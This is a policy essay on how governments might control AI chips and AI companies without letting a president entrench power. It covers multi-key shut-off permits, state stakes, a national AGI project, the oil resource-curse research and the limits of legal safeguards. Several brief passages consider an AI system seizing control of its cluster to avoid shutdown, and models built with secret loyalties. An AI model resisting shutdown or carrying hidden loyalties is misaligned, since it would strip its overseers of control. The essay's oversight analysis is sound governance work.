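| Chips stop when a permit lapses | 3 holders refuse to sign | 5 holders sign |
| Chips run until told to stop | 5 holders sign | 3 holders refuse to sign |

A law that required "five keys out of seven" would guarantee very little unless it also specified whether chips run or stop by default. If chips stop unless five keyholders renew their permits, any three keyholders can shut down every chip in the system by doing nothing. If chips run unless five keyholders order a shutdown, the same three can prevent a shutdown but can't cause one.

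The designer could compensate by changing the number of signatures required. If only three of seven holders had to renew each permit, five would have to refuse before the chips stopped. But permits can also lapse by accident. Suppose they need renewing every week, and each holder independently misses one renewal in twenty. The chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is about 18 per cent if renewal takes five signatures, and about 0.03 per cent if it takes three. A real system could allow for late signatures, but a war or a cyberattack might keep several holders from signing at once.

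Whether a chip runs or stops by default also affects what evidence its owner has of a shutdown. To stop a chip that runs by default, five people must sign an order, which the owner can show to a judge. If a chip stops because its permit has lapsed, there may be no order, and someone whose approval is needed can claim to be still studying the application. The developer is then in much the same position as one whose licence application sits unread.

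This arithmetic works only if the holders decide independently. If the president can appoint and dismiss all seven, the system in effect has one key. Even three loyal holders could shut down a rival if permits lapse by default, or block an order to stop a dangerous system in the president's own cluster if chips run by default. To prevent both, no single authority should choose more than two of the seven, so at least four authorities must share the appointments.

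Separate appointments would be hard to arrange in the United States, because the Constitution does not let Congress appoint officials who carry out federal law. Judges, state governments or allied countries might choose some of the holders instead, although Americans might reasonably object to a foreign veto over their computers. Separate appointments would also offer little protection if all seven holders lived in one city, where the same police force could arrest them in one night.

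### How quickly should a shut-off work?

These protections take time, and a shut-off may be most valuable when time is short. An operator that notices a dangerous system and wants to stop it can switch off its own machines without special chips. A government needs its own shut-off when the operator refuses to do so, or when thieves or the AI system itself have taken control of the cluster.

In that situation, chips that run by default have a serious weakness, because whoever controls the cluster can block the order to stop by disconnecting the cluster from the network. Chips that need a regularly renewed permit would still stop, because a disconnected chip receives no renewal and its permit lapses. This is the best reason to accept the risk that three people could stop everything.

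The length of the permit determines both how fast the shut-off works and how long a court has to prevent abuse. With a seven-day permit, a dangerous cluster could run for up to a week after the holders decided to stop it, and an innocent company would have at most a week to get help from a judge. The court in California took 23 days to block the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. A 30-day permit would have left enough time for that if the company had just renewed it, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run within 30 days.

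Limiting how many chips can be shut down each day would avoid some of this conflict. Suppose chips ran by default and the holders could stop no more than 200,000 a day. They could stop a cluster the size of Colossus in one day but would need about ten weeks to shut down the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States. Courts and voters would have time to respond to a general shutdown, while the government could still deal quickly with one dangerous cluster. The limit wouldn't work with permits that lapse, because the holders could stop every chip at once by refusing to sign.

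The law could also make fast orders temporary. Two holders might be able to stop one cluster for 72 hours, after which it would restart unless five agreed to extend the order. The law would have to prevent the same two from repeating the order. A president with two loyal holders could still silence a rival for three days, which might matter just before an election. That risk still seems preferable to letting three people shut down every cluster in the country, at least until someone shows that a dangerous system would escape its operator's control and need to be stopped within hours.

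Lapsing permits would then be a last resort for the few clusters large enough to train the most dangerous models, where a hijacker might block an order to stop. Smaller clusters and the chips that run existing models could operate without permits, so a newspaper that owned a few chips would not need anyone's permission to keep using them.

The armed forces would probably ask for chips that can't be disabled remotely, since an enemy who stole the keys could otherwise shut down their chips in a war. That is a reasonable request, but if Congress granted it, a general shutdown would leave the executive with the only large clusters still running.

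## Public ownership and a single national AI project

A government that owns its AI chips doesn't have to order anyone else to supply them. A cloud company can challenge a priority order in court, but an agency that runs its own data centre takes its instructions from the president. Some forms of public ownership, though, give a president very little control.

| Form | What an executive can decide | What stays outside its control |
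|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | How to vote its shares, and how to use any veto in the deal | Which models the company trains, and who uses them |
| Public research cluster | Who gets time on the government's own chips | Private clusters |
| Contractual control | What a developer builds for the government, and under what security rules | The developer's other work, and whether it signs the next contract |
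| Merged national project | What to train, who works on it and who may use the result | Whatever the law creating the project reserves for others, such as its budget |

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes "soft" nationalisation. Other writers use "soft nationalisation" to mean control through contracts, so the label is a poor guide to how much power a president would gain.

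### Shares in AI companies

The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier administrations also bought into private companies, but usually during a war or crisis and with approval from Congress, as in the 2008 bank rescue. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven says the Trump administration acquired its stakes without that approval.

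Most of the money went to Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that Intel had agreed to give the government about 10 per cent of the company in return for up to $8.9 billion in grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The stake comes with no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, and Intel said at the time that the government would vote with the board on most matters.

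On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take similar stakes in AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, had just proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. The next month the Financial Times reported a smaller plan from OpenAI's Sam Altman, under which leading AI companies would give 5 per cent of their shares to American sovereign funds (summarised in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

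Trump returned to the idea in an interview with TIME. When asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). But he flatly rejected nationalising the leading developers (TGCOM24, *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*).

If every share carries one vote, a government that owns a fraction *s* of the shares needs more than (0.5 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*) of the other votes to pass a proposal. With a 5 per cent stake it needs about 47 per cent of them, and with 10 per cent, as at Intel, about 44 per cent, so it can do little without other shareholders' support. With the half stake Sanders proposed, the government could block any proposal and would need only one more vote to pass its own.

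Shares don't always carry equal votes, however. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with a small fraction of its shares. A government could own half of a company's value with no votes at all, or a single share with a veto. The American government received such a "golden share" in U.S. Steel when Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025. The company's charter gives Donald Trump, by name, a veto over certain decisions, such as closing some plants, while he is president. The veto then passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary warned that Trump would use the veto, the Wall Street Journal reported. A golden share in an AI developer could cover the release of a model or the choice of customers, and would give a president far more control than the Intel stake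 does.

A president can also influence a company without the government owning any of it. On 23 November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after rejecting his offer to return. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Trump had lobbied for him and said afterwards that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do". *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a report that Trump dialled into the board meeting. Nvidia's share price rose more than 31 per cent that day, so the directors may have been serving their shareholders as well as the president. But Nvidia also depends on his administration for export licences.

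If the government had owned part of Nvidia, it would also have had a financial interest in granting those licences. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking, a 5 per cent government stake in the company would be worth $70 billion. A rule that hurt OpenAI's competitors and raised OpenAI's value by 2 per cent would add $1.4 billion to that stake. DeHaven compares a government in this position to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia, but worried that it might expose the government to charges of insider trading.

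The main danger of a minority stake is therefore favouritism. The stake doesn't give the president a private AI workforce. Officials can already favour the company through licences and contracts, but a stake makes this more tempting and, if Congress never voted on the stake, harder to supervise.

### Research clusters and contracts

A public research cluster gives the executive working chips. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. If each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, Solstice would hold a little over 1 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Under the assumptions used earlier, it could run between 850,000 and 8.5 million copies of a model.

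Public clusters can also spread power. The Energy Department gives outside researchers up to 60 per cent of the time on its leading supercomputers through INCITE, a programme in which other scientists judge the applications. A university that could train its own models on such a machine would depend less on the large AI companies and could test their claims. The university would keep that independence only as long as scientists decided who got time. A president who could reassign the machine to the White House would gain a large cluster without buying or seizing anything, though he would also need a capable model to run on it.

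Under contractual control, the developers stay private, but the government pays for much of their work and sets the conditions. It might require security clearances for their staff, government guards at their data centres, or first use of every new model. A developer with many other customers can refuse such terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's. If the government becomes its main customer, refusing could force it to close. Contracts could then give the executive much of the control that comes with ownership, without Congress having to debate a law.

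### Proposals for a national project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the recommendation as a sign that the idea was gaining influence in American politics.

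The program the commission proposed was less drastic than its name suggests. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive broad powers to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give their supplies a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. The government would have gained control through contracts on a very large scale, and several developers could have taken part.

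In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers submit their most advanced systems to an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The programme would also draw up options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work) if it seemed likely to arise. The bill would not itself nationalise any company, but it would put the executive in charge of writing the plan for doing so.

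The original Manhattan Project also relied on contractors. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford under the army's direction. The project was secret even within the government. In June 1943 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded Senator Harry Truman to drop his committee's questions about the project's plants. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, after he became president. Stimson and his colleagues told a few congressional leaders in 1944 because they needed money, and the project spent about $2 billion before most members of Congress knew what it was for.

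Roosevelt did not use the Manhattan Project to entrench himself, and an atomic bomb would hardly have helped him control Congress. An AI system could help a president do that, because the same system that designs weapons could also analyse a senator's email or plan an election campaign.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether merging the West's leading projects would make the world safer. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that it would not, because of the power that the merged project would hold. They are far more confident that the question is uncertain than they are in this conclusion.

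They expect that merging AI projects into one would concentrate power in three ways. It would remove rivals who have both the expertise to spot misconduct and a reason to expose it. It would reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI, because the project would not face the competition that pushes companies to sell their best products. It would also tie the project more closely to the government, because a president could give it attention that would otherwise be divided among several companies.

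The law could require a national project to let private companies adapt and sell its models, and could forbid it from lobbying or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson think these protections would be weaker than competition because the project could abandon them without losing any customers. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power.

More projects would also mean more people who might abuse their AI. Let there be *n* projects, each with a leader who has a small probability *r* of trying to seize power. If each of the other projects independently has a probability *d* of stopping the attempt, the chance of a successful seizure is roughly:

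*n* × *r* × (1 − *d*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

The table gives this chance as a multiple of *r*, the risk from a single project.

| Projects | Each rival stops 10% of attempts | Each rival stops 30% | Each rival stops 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Five projects are safer than one only if each rival has at least a roughly one-in-three chance of stopping an attempt to seize power. The case for several projects therefore depends on whether they can see enough of one another's work to warn of an attempt, and whether anyone would act on the warning.

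This simple model probably understates the risk from the merged project. A single project would have more compute than any of the five, so an attempt would be more likely to succeed, and its leader might be a president who also commanded the army. But the five companies are not fully independent of one another. If one president could put pressure on all of them through their licences and contracts, having five companies would give much less protection than the table suggests.

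Hadshar and Davidson also suggest ways to limit a leading project without breaking it up. One is to make it sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the "effective compute" used for its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. At the growth rates used earlier, the models it had to sell would be roughly six to 14 months behind its best. The rule would be most useful if the leader kept its algorithms secret, because rivals might then fall much further behind without it.

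They also reject the argument that high costs will force all the projects to merge anyway. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. The government could protect national security through contracts and partnerships with several companies. Several countries could also run a project jointly, so that no single president controlled it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this option, but Forethought describes the research as unfinished and does not plan to continue it.

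### Would one project be more secure?

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get the government's best protection against spies. But it would be a more valuable target, and a very large one might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Forethought concludes that the overall effect on security is unclear, and suggests the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. Katzke and Futerman point out that the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy.

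The case for merging AI projects would be much stronger if it were impossible to secure more than one. A thief who stole a model that could help make a pathogen might do irreversible harm, however well rival companies kept one another honest. But nobody seems to have shown that securing several projects is impossible, and companies already have a strong commercial reason to protect their best models from theft.

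### Racing with China

American companies would have less reason to rush if they were merged into a single project, although teams within a project can compete too. The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Combining the companies' chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down and test its systems at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond with its own national project, and a president who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause.

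Katzke and Futerman make a more general argument against racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Its rivals would then have good reason to attack the project before it finished. The country could also lose control of the system and be overpowered by it. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over foreign armies. A race would make this concentration of power worse because the project would have to work quickly and secretly.

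One model treats the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. It should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9.

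Those payoffs are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on the prize for racing alone. If that prize were worth 8, *p* would have to be more than one in three. If it were worth more than 10, each country would do better by racing no matter what the other did.

The model also treats each country as one player, although a president and the citizens may want different things. Katzke and Futerman count the loss of liberal democracy as a harm of winning the race. Most citizens would be harmed by it, but a president who wanted to escape elections might see it as a benefit. Katzke and Futerman's argument gives Congress and voters a good reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter that kind of president, the kind they should worry about most.

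### State ownership and innovation

Thierer objects to every form of state ownership for much the same reason he objects to licensing: he thinks it would slow innovation. In his view, people learn which technologies work when many companies can try and fail in a market, whereas officials who part-owned AI companies would have to choose which ones to support. He would rather deal with AI's dangers through general regulations and share its profits through broad taxes.

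The Manhattan Project shows that governments can develop technology quickly, although it had one clear goal and no customers to please. Thierer's point also gives a reason to worry less about entrenchment, because a national project that fell behind private or foreign developers would give its president less power over them.

Thierer also warns that state control of communications technology threatens free speech. In July 1918, during the First World War, Congress authorised President Woodrow Wilson to take over the US telephone and telegraph networks. As Thierer might have predicted, Wilson put them under a censor, Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who was already barring socialist and antiwar publications from the mail. Burleson wanted the government to keep the networks permanently, but Congress returned them to their owners on schedule a year later, because it had set the terms of the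 takeover and still had the power to enforce them.

### The danger from company heads

The Pentagon's complaint that nobody had elected Anthropic's executives applies to every private AI developer. Congress can impeach a president or cut off a national project's funding, but it has no such power over the chief executive of an AI company. At a company like Meta, even the other shareholders can't outvote the founder. Much of a company's work is a trade secret, whereas a government agency has to answer at least some questions from Congress, auditors and the press. Some of Trump's supporters share Sanders's complaint. Lichtenberg reports that Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* has repeatedly attacked the power that AI gives to a few unelected technologists.

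Company heads might also be able to abuse advanced AI before any politician could, because they would see a new system's abilities first. Davidson and colleagues considered them the people most likely to build a secret loyalty into such a system. If AI systems were powerful enough to defeat an army, a chief executive who privately controlled them might be more dangerous than a president whose generals, judges and staff could still refuse to help.

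The president commands soldiers, police and prosecutors, unlike the head of OpenAI, and AI in 2026 is nowhere near powerful enough to offset that advantage. A government can also regulate, tax or break up a company, which has no such powers over the government. For now, the most serious danger is probably an executive with advanced AI rather than a company with it, but that could change as the technology improves.

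A national project might well leave the same company heads and managers in charge, as the army did when it hired DuPont, because the government would need people who knew how to train frontier models. They would then have the state's authority as well as the company's technology, and no independent regulator above them. If unaccountable company heads are the problem, independent regulation of several companies seems a better answer, provided the regulator doesn't take orders from the president.

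### The United Arab Emirates

The ruling family of Abu Dhabi already combines political power with control of AI companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He chairs G42, the country's leading AI company, and MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI worldwide. He also chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

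The Pentagon had to threaten Anthropic, punish it and defend that punishment in two courts because the company's managers did not answer to the Pentagon. In Abu Dhabi, the security adviser chairs G42 and could ask it for a model without restrictions. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track its users' conversations and movements. The Associated Press found that G42 was the app's only registered shareholder. ToTok denied spying on its users.

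Foreign suppliers provide one check. G42 depends on American chips, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. In 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, subject to security conditions. These arrangements serve the American interest in keeping the technology from China, but they do little to protect Emiratis who want to criticise their government.

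The United Arab Emirates is not evidence that control of AI lets a leader escape elections, because its rulers never faced competitive ones. Hereditary monarchs choose the president. Half of the Federal National Council's forty members are elected, but the council can only advise. The ruling family was already secure in power when it took up AI, and it paid for AI mostly with oil money.

### What happened when governments took over oil

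Oil is a useful comparison because many governments nationalised it at about the same time. Political scientists have long suspected a "resource curse", in which autocrats use oil money to buy support and keep taxes low, and so face less pressure to democratise.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no such curse. They objected that earlier studies mostly compared different countries over short periods. Weak institutions might keep a country from developing other industries and from becoming democratic, which would make oil look like the cause of both problems. They therefore followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and measured democracy using the Polity index on a scale from 0 to 100.

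Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found only eight where democracy tended to fall as resource wealth rose. It tended to rise in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also ran a regression on 163 countries, using "fixed effects" to remove differences between countries that stay constant over time, and found that more oil income went with slightly more democracy.

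Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found a curse that began around 1980. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

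Data going back to 1800 can hide such a change, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Andersen and Ross also argue that following oil producers over time isn't enough, because many countries without oil became democratic in the same years. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil moved to democracy at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

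To test this, they kept Haber and Menaldo's model but let the effect of oil change after a chosen break year. In simplified form, oil income has an effect *b* on democracy before the break and *b* + *c* after it. With a break in 1980, *c* was negative and statistically significant. The total effect after the break, *b* + *c*, was also negative and significant for every break year they tried from 1982 to 1990. When they allowed oil five years to affect politics instead of one, the effect was almost five times as large and appeared earlier.

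Oil income has a real but modest effect on democracy scores, and the size of the effect depends on the details of the model. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point over five years if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. By the study's own calculation, oil explains only about 3 per cent of the changes in democracy scores among the main producers after 1984.

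They also acknowledge that their evidence is weakest on the role of nationalisation. They think governments' new control of oil profits caused the change, but say they "cannot prove" it without better data on when each country nationalised. Oil prices also rose sharply in 1973–74 and 1978–79, so governments might have become richer even if foreign companies had kept their old share. The study shows a change around the time of the nationalisations, but not that countries that nationalised became less democratic than those that didn't.

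### From oil to compute

If Andersen and Ross are right, who received the profits from oil mattered more than how much oil a country had. That is a reason to worry more about state ownership of AI than about a large private AI industry. But their findings concern autocracies that failed to become democracies. Other studies they cite found no average effect of oil on countries that were already democratic. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the field, also concludes that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. The evidence therefore applies much better to the Emirates than to the United States.

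AI profits are also far too small to free an American president from relying on taxpayers. The federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year. For Sanders's half share to provide a tenth of that, the AI companies would have to earn $1 trillion in profit a year and pay all of it to shareholders. The money would normally go to the Treasury, where the president can't spend it without an appropriation from Congress.

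AI could weaken a ruler's dependence on the public in a way that oil can't, because it might eventually do some of the work of soldiers and officials. Oil money only pays these people, who can still refuse orders. The oil studies can't test this effect of AI. In other respects, compute is a less reliable source of power for a regime than oil, because chips become outdated within a few years and the engineers who use them can leave.

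The comparison is most useful for deciding who should control the money from any public stake. A fund that the president could spend without Congress would most resemble the arrangement in the oil autocracies. Alaska instead pays part of its oil fund's earnings to residents each year. A national AI fund that did the same would leave a president much less to hand out to supporters, though he could still campaign on raising the payment.

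## Institutional safeguards and how they have held up

A dividend from AI profits would protect the public only as long as the president kept paying it. Other safeguards on compute, such as inspectors general and reporting duties, have the same weakness. They usually restrain an executive who accepts limits, but a leader who wanted to escape elections would try to disable them. Each safeguard should therefore be judged by whether it would still work against such a leader.

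### Two lists of proposals

Sastry and colleagues end their case for compute governance with five guardrails. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and should protect privacy through methods such as reports that reveal only whether a company complied. They should restrict compute in advance only to prevent harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. They should review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. Every control should have limits, in a statute if possible, on what officials can restrict, what they can ask and whom they can regulate. The suggested procedures include public comment on draft rules, judicial review, whistleblower protection, advisory boards, public reports, and inspectors general inside the regulator.

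The first four guardrails reduce the power that anyone could abuse. The fifth matters most against a hostile executive, but several of its procedures depend on officials the president can dismiss.

To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues propose rules for the use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and a distribution of power that stops any small group from discarding the rules. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law, bar government AI from serving a party's interests, and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. The technical measures include security against even a company's most senior executives. Testers would also try to plant a secret loyalty in a model to see whether anyone noticed.

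They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but give several reasons to adopt them anyway. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Removing some safeguards would hurt other powerful people, who might resist. And many leaders may be opportunists who would never plan a coup but might attempt one given an easy chance.

The first reason looks weaker since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the department could not change the company's terms but could exclude it and sign with a competitor. The point about opportunists is more persuasive, because a safeguard that a determined president could defeat in six months may still stop one unwilling to spend that long.

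### Narrow laws

A narrow licensing law would name the test that a model must pass, give officials 30 days to decide, require them to explain any refusal in writing, and expire after a few years. Written reasons are useful because a court can assess them, as in ABC's case, where the judge found the FCC's explanation not credible.

Narrow laws have worked better at stopping presidents from acting than at making them act. The list of powers in the emergency statute was enough to defeat Trump's tariffs. The TikTok law allowed only one delay of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way, but Trump postponed enforcement repeatedly and no court stopped him. Importers who pay an unlawful tariff have an obvious reason to sue, but few people can show a court that they were harmed by the government's failure to enforce a law against an app.

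A law that forbids the seizure of chips would therefore be easier to enforce than one that orders the president to report the government's own clusters or enforce a training limit against a friendly company. An agency can also easily avoid public comment, at least at first. Commerce put its rule on remote access to chips into effect immediately and took comments afterwards.

Expiry dates have a better design than record, since Congress has kept renewing the Defense Production Act.

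### Separate agencies under one president

Congress could assign the chip registry, licensing, allocation and enforcement to four different agencies. An official who wanted to punish a newspaper's cloud provider would then need help from people in several of them. In 1974, Congress similarly split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

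Separate agencies can check the president only if they can refuse his orders. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft regulations to the White House for review. In June, he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause.

The legal basis for such dismissals is now much firmer. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection violates the separation of powers, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

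Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. Voters then know whom to blame. In his view, an "independent" agency often becomes more obedient to Congress and no more answerable to the public. The argument is serious because a chip regulator that nobody could dismiss might abuse its power or fall under the influence of the companies it regulated. But it assumes that voters can still remove the president, which they can't do once the executive is entrenched.

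The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the members of dozens of similar commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure. But in a separate case the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". In *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Bomboy (2026) calls that ruling narrow and notes that the administration had given the governor no chance to argue her case. A new compute regulator would have no comparable history to rely on.

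The decision also rules out part of what Davidson and colleagues suggest for a national AI project, which is that the legislature might have to approve removals from its top posts. In 1926 the Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster, and *Slaughter* reaffirms that decision. The Senate can still refuse to confirm a nominee.

Congress can also require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority of votes, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Suppose a compute commission has five seats, three of them held by the president's party, and needs four votes to act. Any order would need at least one vote from the other party. If the president dismissed both opposition members, the remaining three would be too few to act.

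Supermajority rules work better for a commission that can shut down or requisition chips than for one that grants licences. If vacancies prevent the commission from acting, chip owners are protected from shutdowns and seizures, but developers who need licences can't get them and would have to plead with the White House to fill the seats. The law could treat unanswered applications as approved, but a president could then empty the commission to spare a favoured company from review.

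A chip registry might be safer in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress. The president appoints its head to a 15-year term with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove them. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer Congress can remove may not execute the law, so the GAO could not grant licences. It might be able to keep records and inspect clusters on Congress's behalf, because the Court accepted in *Slaughter* that not every office Congress creates has executive power. But the GAO can't make the executive act on what it finds. In 2025 it concluded several times that the administration had unlawfully withheld money, and officials dismissed the findings.

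### Courts

The president can't dismiss judges, so courts have an advantage over every safeguard inside the executive. They have ruled against the executive on tariffs, on ABC's licences and on one of the two designations of Anthropic. But their orders have limited reach, they act slowly, and they depend on others for enforcement.

WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Limits Universal Injunctions* (2025) explains the main limit on the reach of court orders. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 on 27 June 2025 that federal courts lack authority to issue universal injunctions, which had stopped the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people who had not sued. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent, as quoted by the Yale Journal on Regulation, that until every affected person wins an injunction, "the Government may act lawlessly indefinitely".

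The *CASA* ruling would have little effect on the five companies that own most AI compute, since each can afford to sue for itself. It matters more to the thousands of customers who might lose rented chips under a priority order. They could bring a class action, which McGuireWoods notes is still available. On 10 July 2025, 13 days after the ruling, a federal judge in New Hampshire blocked the birthright citizenship order at issue in *CASA* through a class action.

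McGuireWoods also notes that courts may still be able to set aside an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. But export licensing, the power over AI chips that the American government uses most, is exempt from that review.

The speed of these safeguards varies widely. Anthropic won its first injunction in 23 days, ABC waited about 210 days after the FCC's order, and Slaughter lost her case 15 months after her dismissal. She was out of office for most of that time because the Supreme Court suspended a lower court's order to reinstate her. Courts work better against abuses that are slow or reversible, such as an unlawful tariff, than against those that are neither, such as a training run.

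Courts also depend on the executive to obey their orders. If an official defies one, the judge may send the US Marshals, but they belong to the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. In July 2025 the Washington Post found that plaintiffs or judges had accused the administration of defying or evading court orders in about a third of the more than 160 lawsuits with a substantive ruling against it. These accusations may not all be justified, and the administration did comply with many orders, including the tariff decision. Still, the share is much too high to assume that the executive will obey.

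### Approval by the legislature

Congress used to write laws that delegated a power to the president but let one or both houses cancel its use without his signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" 7–2. The House alone had voted to overturn a decision letting Jagdish Rai Chadha, an immigrant, stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. Justice White wrote in dissent that the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 statutory provisions.

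Section 706 of the Communications Act, one of the provisions now in doubt, lets both houses of Congress vote to end the president's wartime power over wire facilities. After *Chadha*, a resolution he did not sign would probably have no legal force.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally had the same mechanism. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency on the southern border to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both houses voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41, and Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, well short of the required two-thirds.

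The legislature can also disable the procedure that forces a vote. In March 2025 the Republican House majority adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions to end the emergency on which certain tariffs were based. The deadline for a vote therefore never arrived.

A president can keep a power that lasts until Congress disapproves if he has enough allies to sustain a veto, either 34 of 100 senators or 146 of 435 representatives. He needs a majority in both houses if the power lapses unless Congress approves it. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill first introduced in 2019, would end most national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. A Senate committee approved the bill that year with bipartisan support, but Congress has not passed it.

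A similar rule for compute might allow an emergency shutdown or seizure for a week, then end it unless both houses voted to continue. A president could still act alone for that week, and a frightened Congress might approve almost anything, as it did in 1942. But the president would need majority support in both houses to continue, whereas now his opponents need two-thirds of each house to end an emergency over his veto.

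Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. The bill uses the weaker rule. Commerce would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and certain other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. The committee approved the bill almost unanimously in January 2026. It is modeled on the law on arms sales, under which Congress has never managed to block a sale by joint resolution. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

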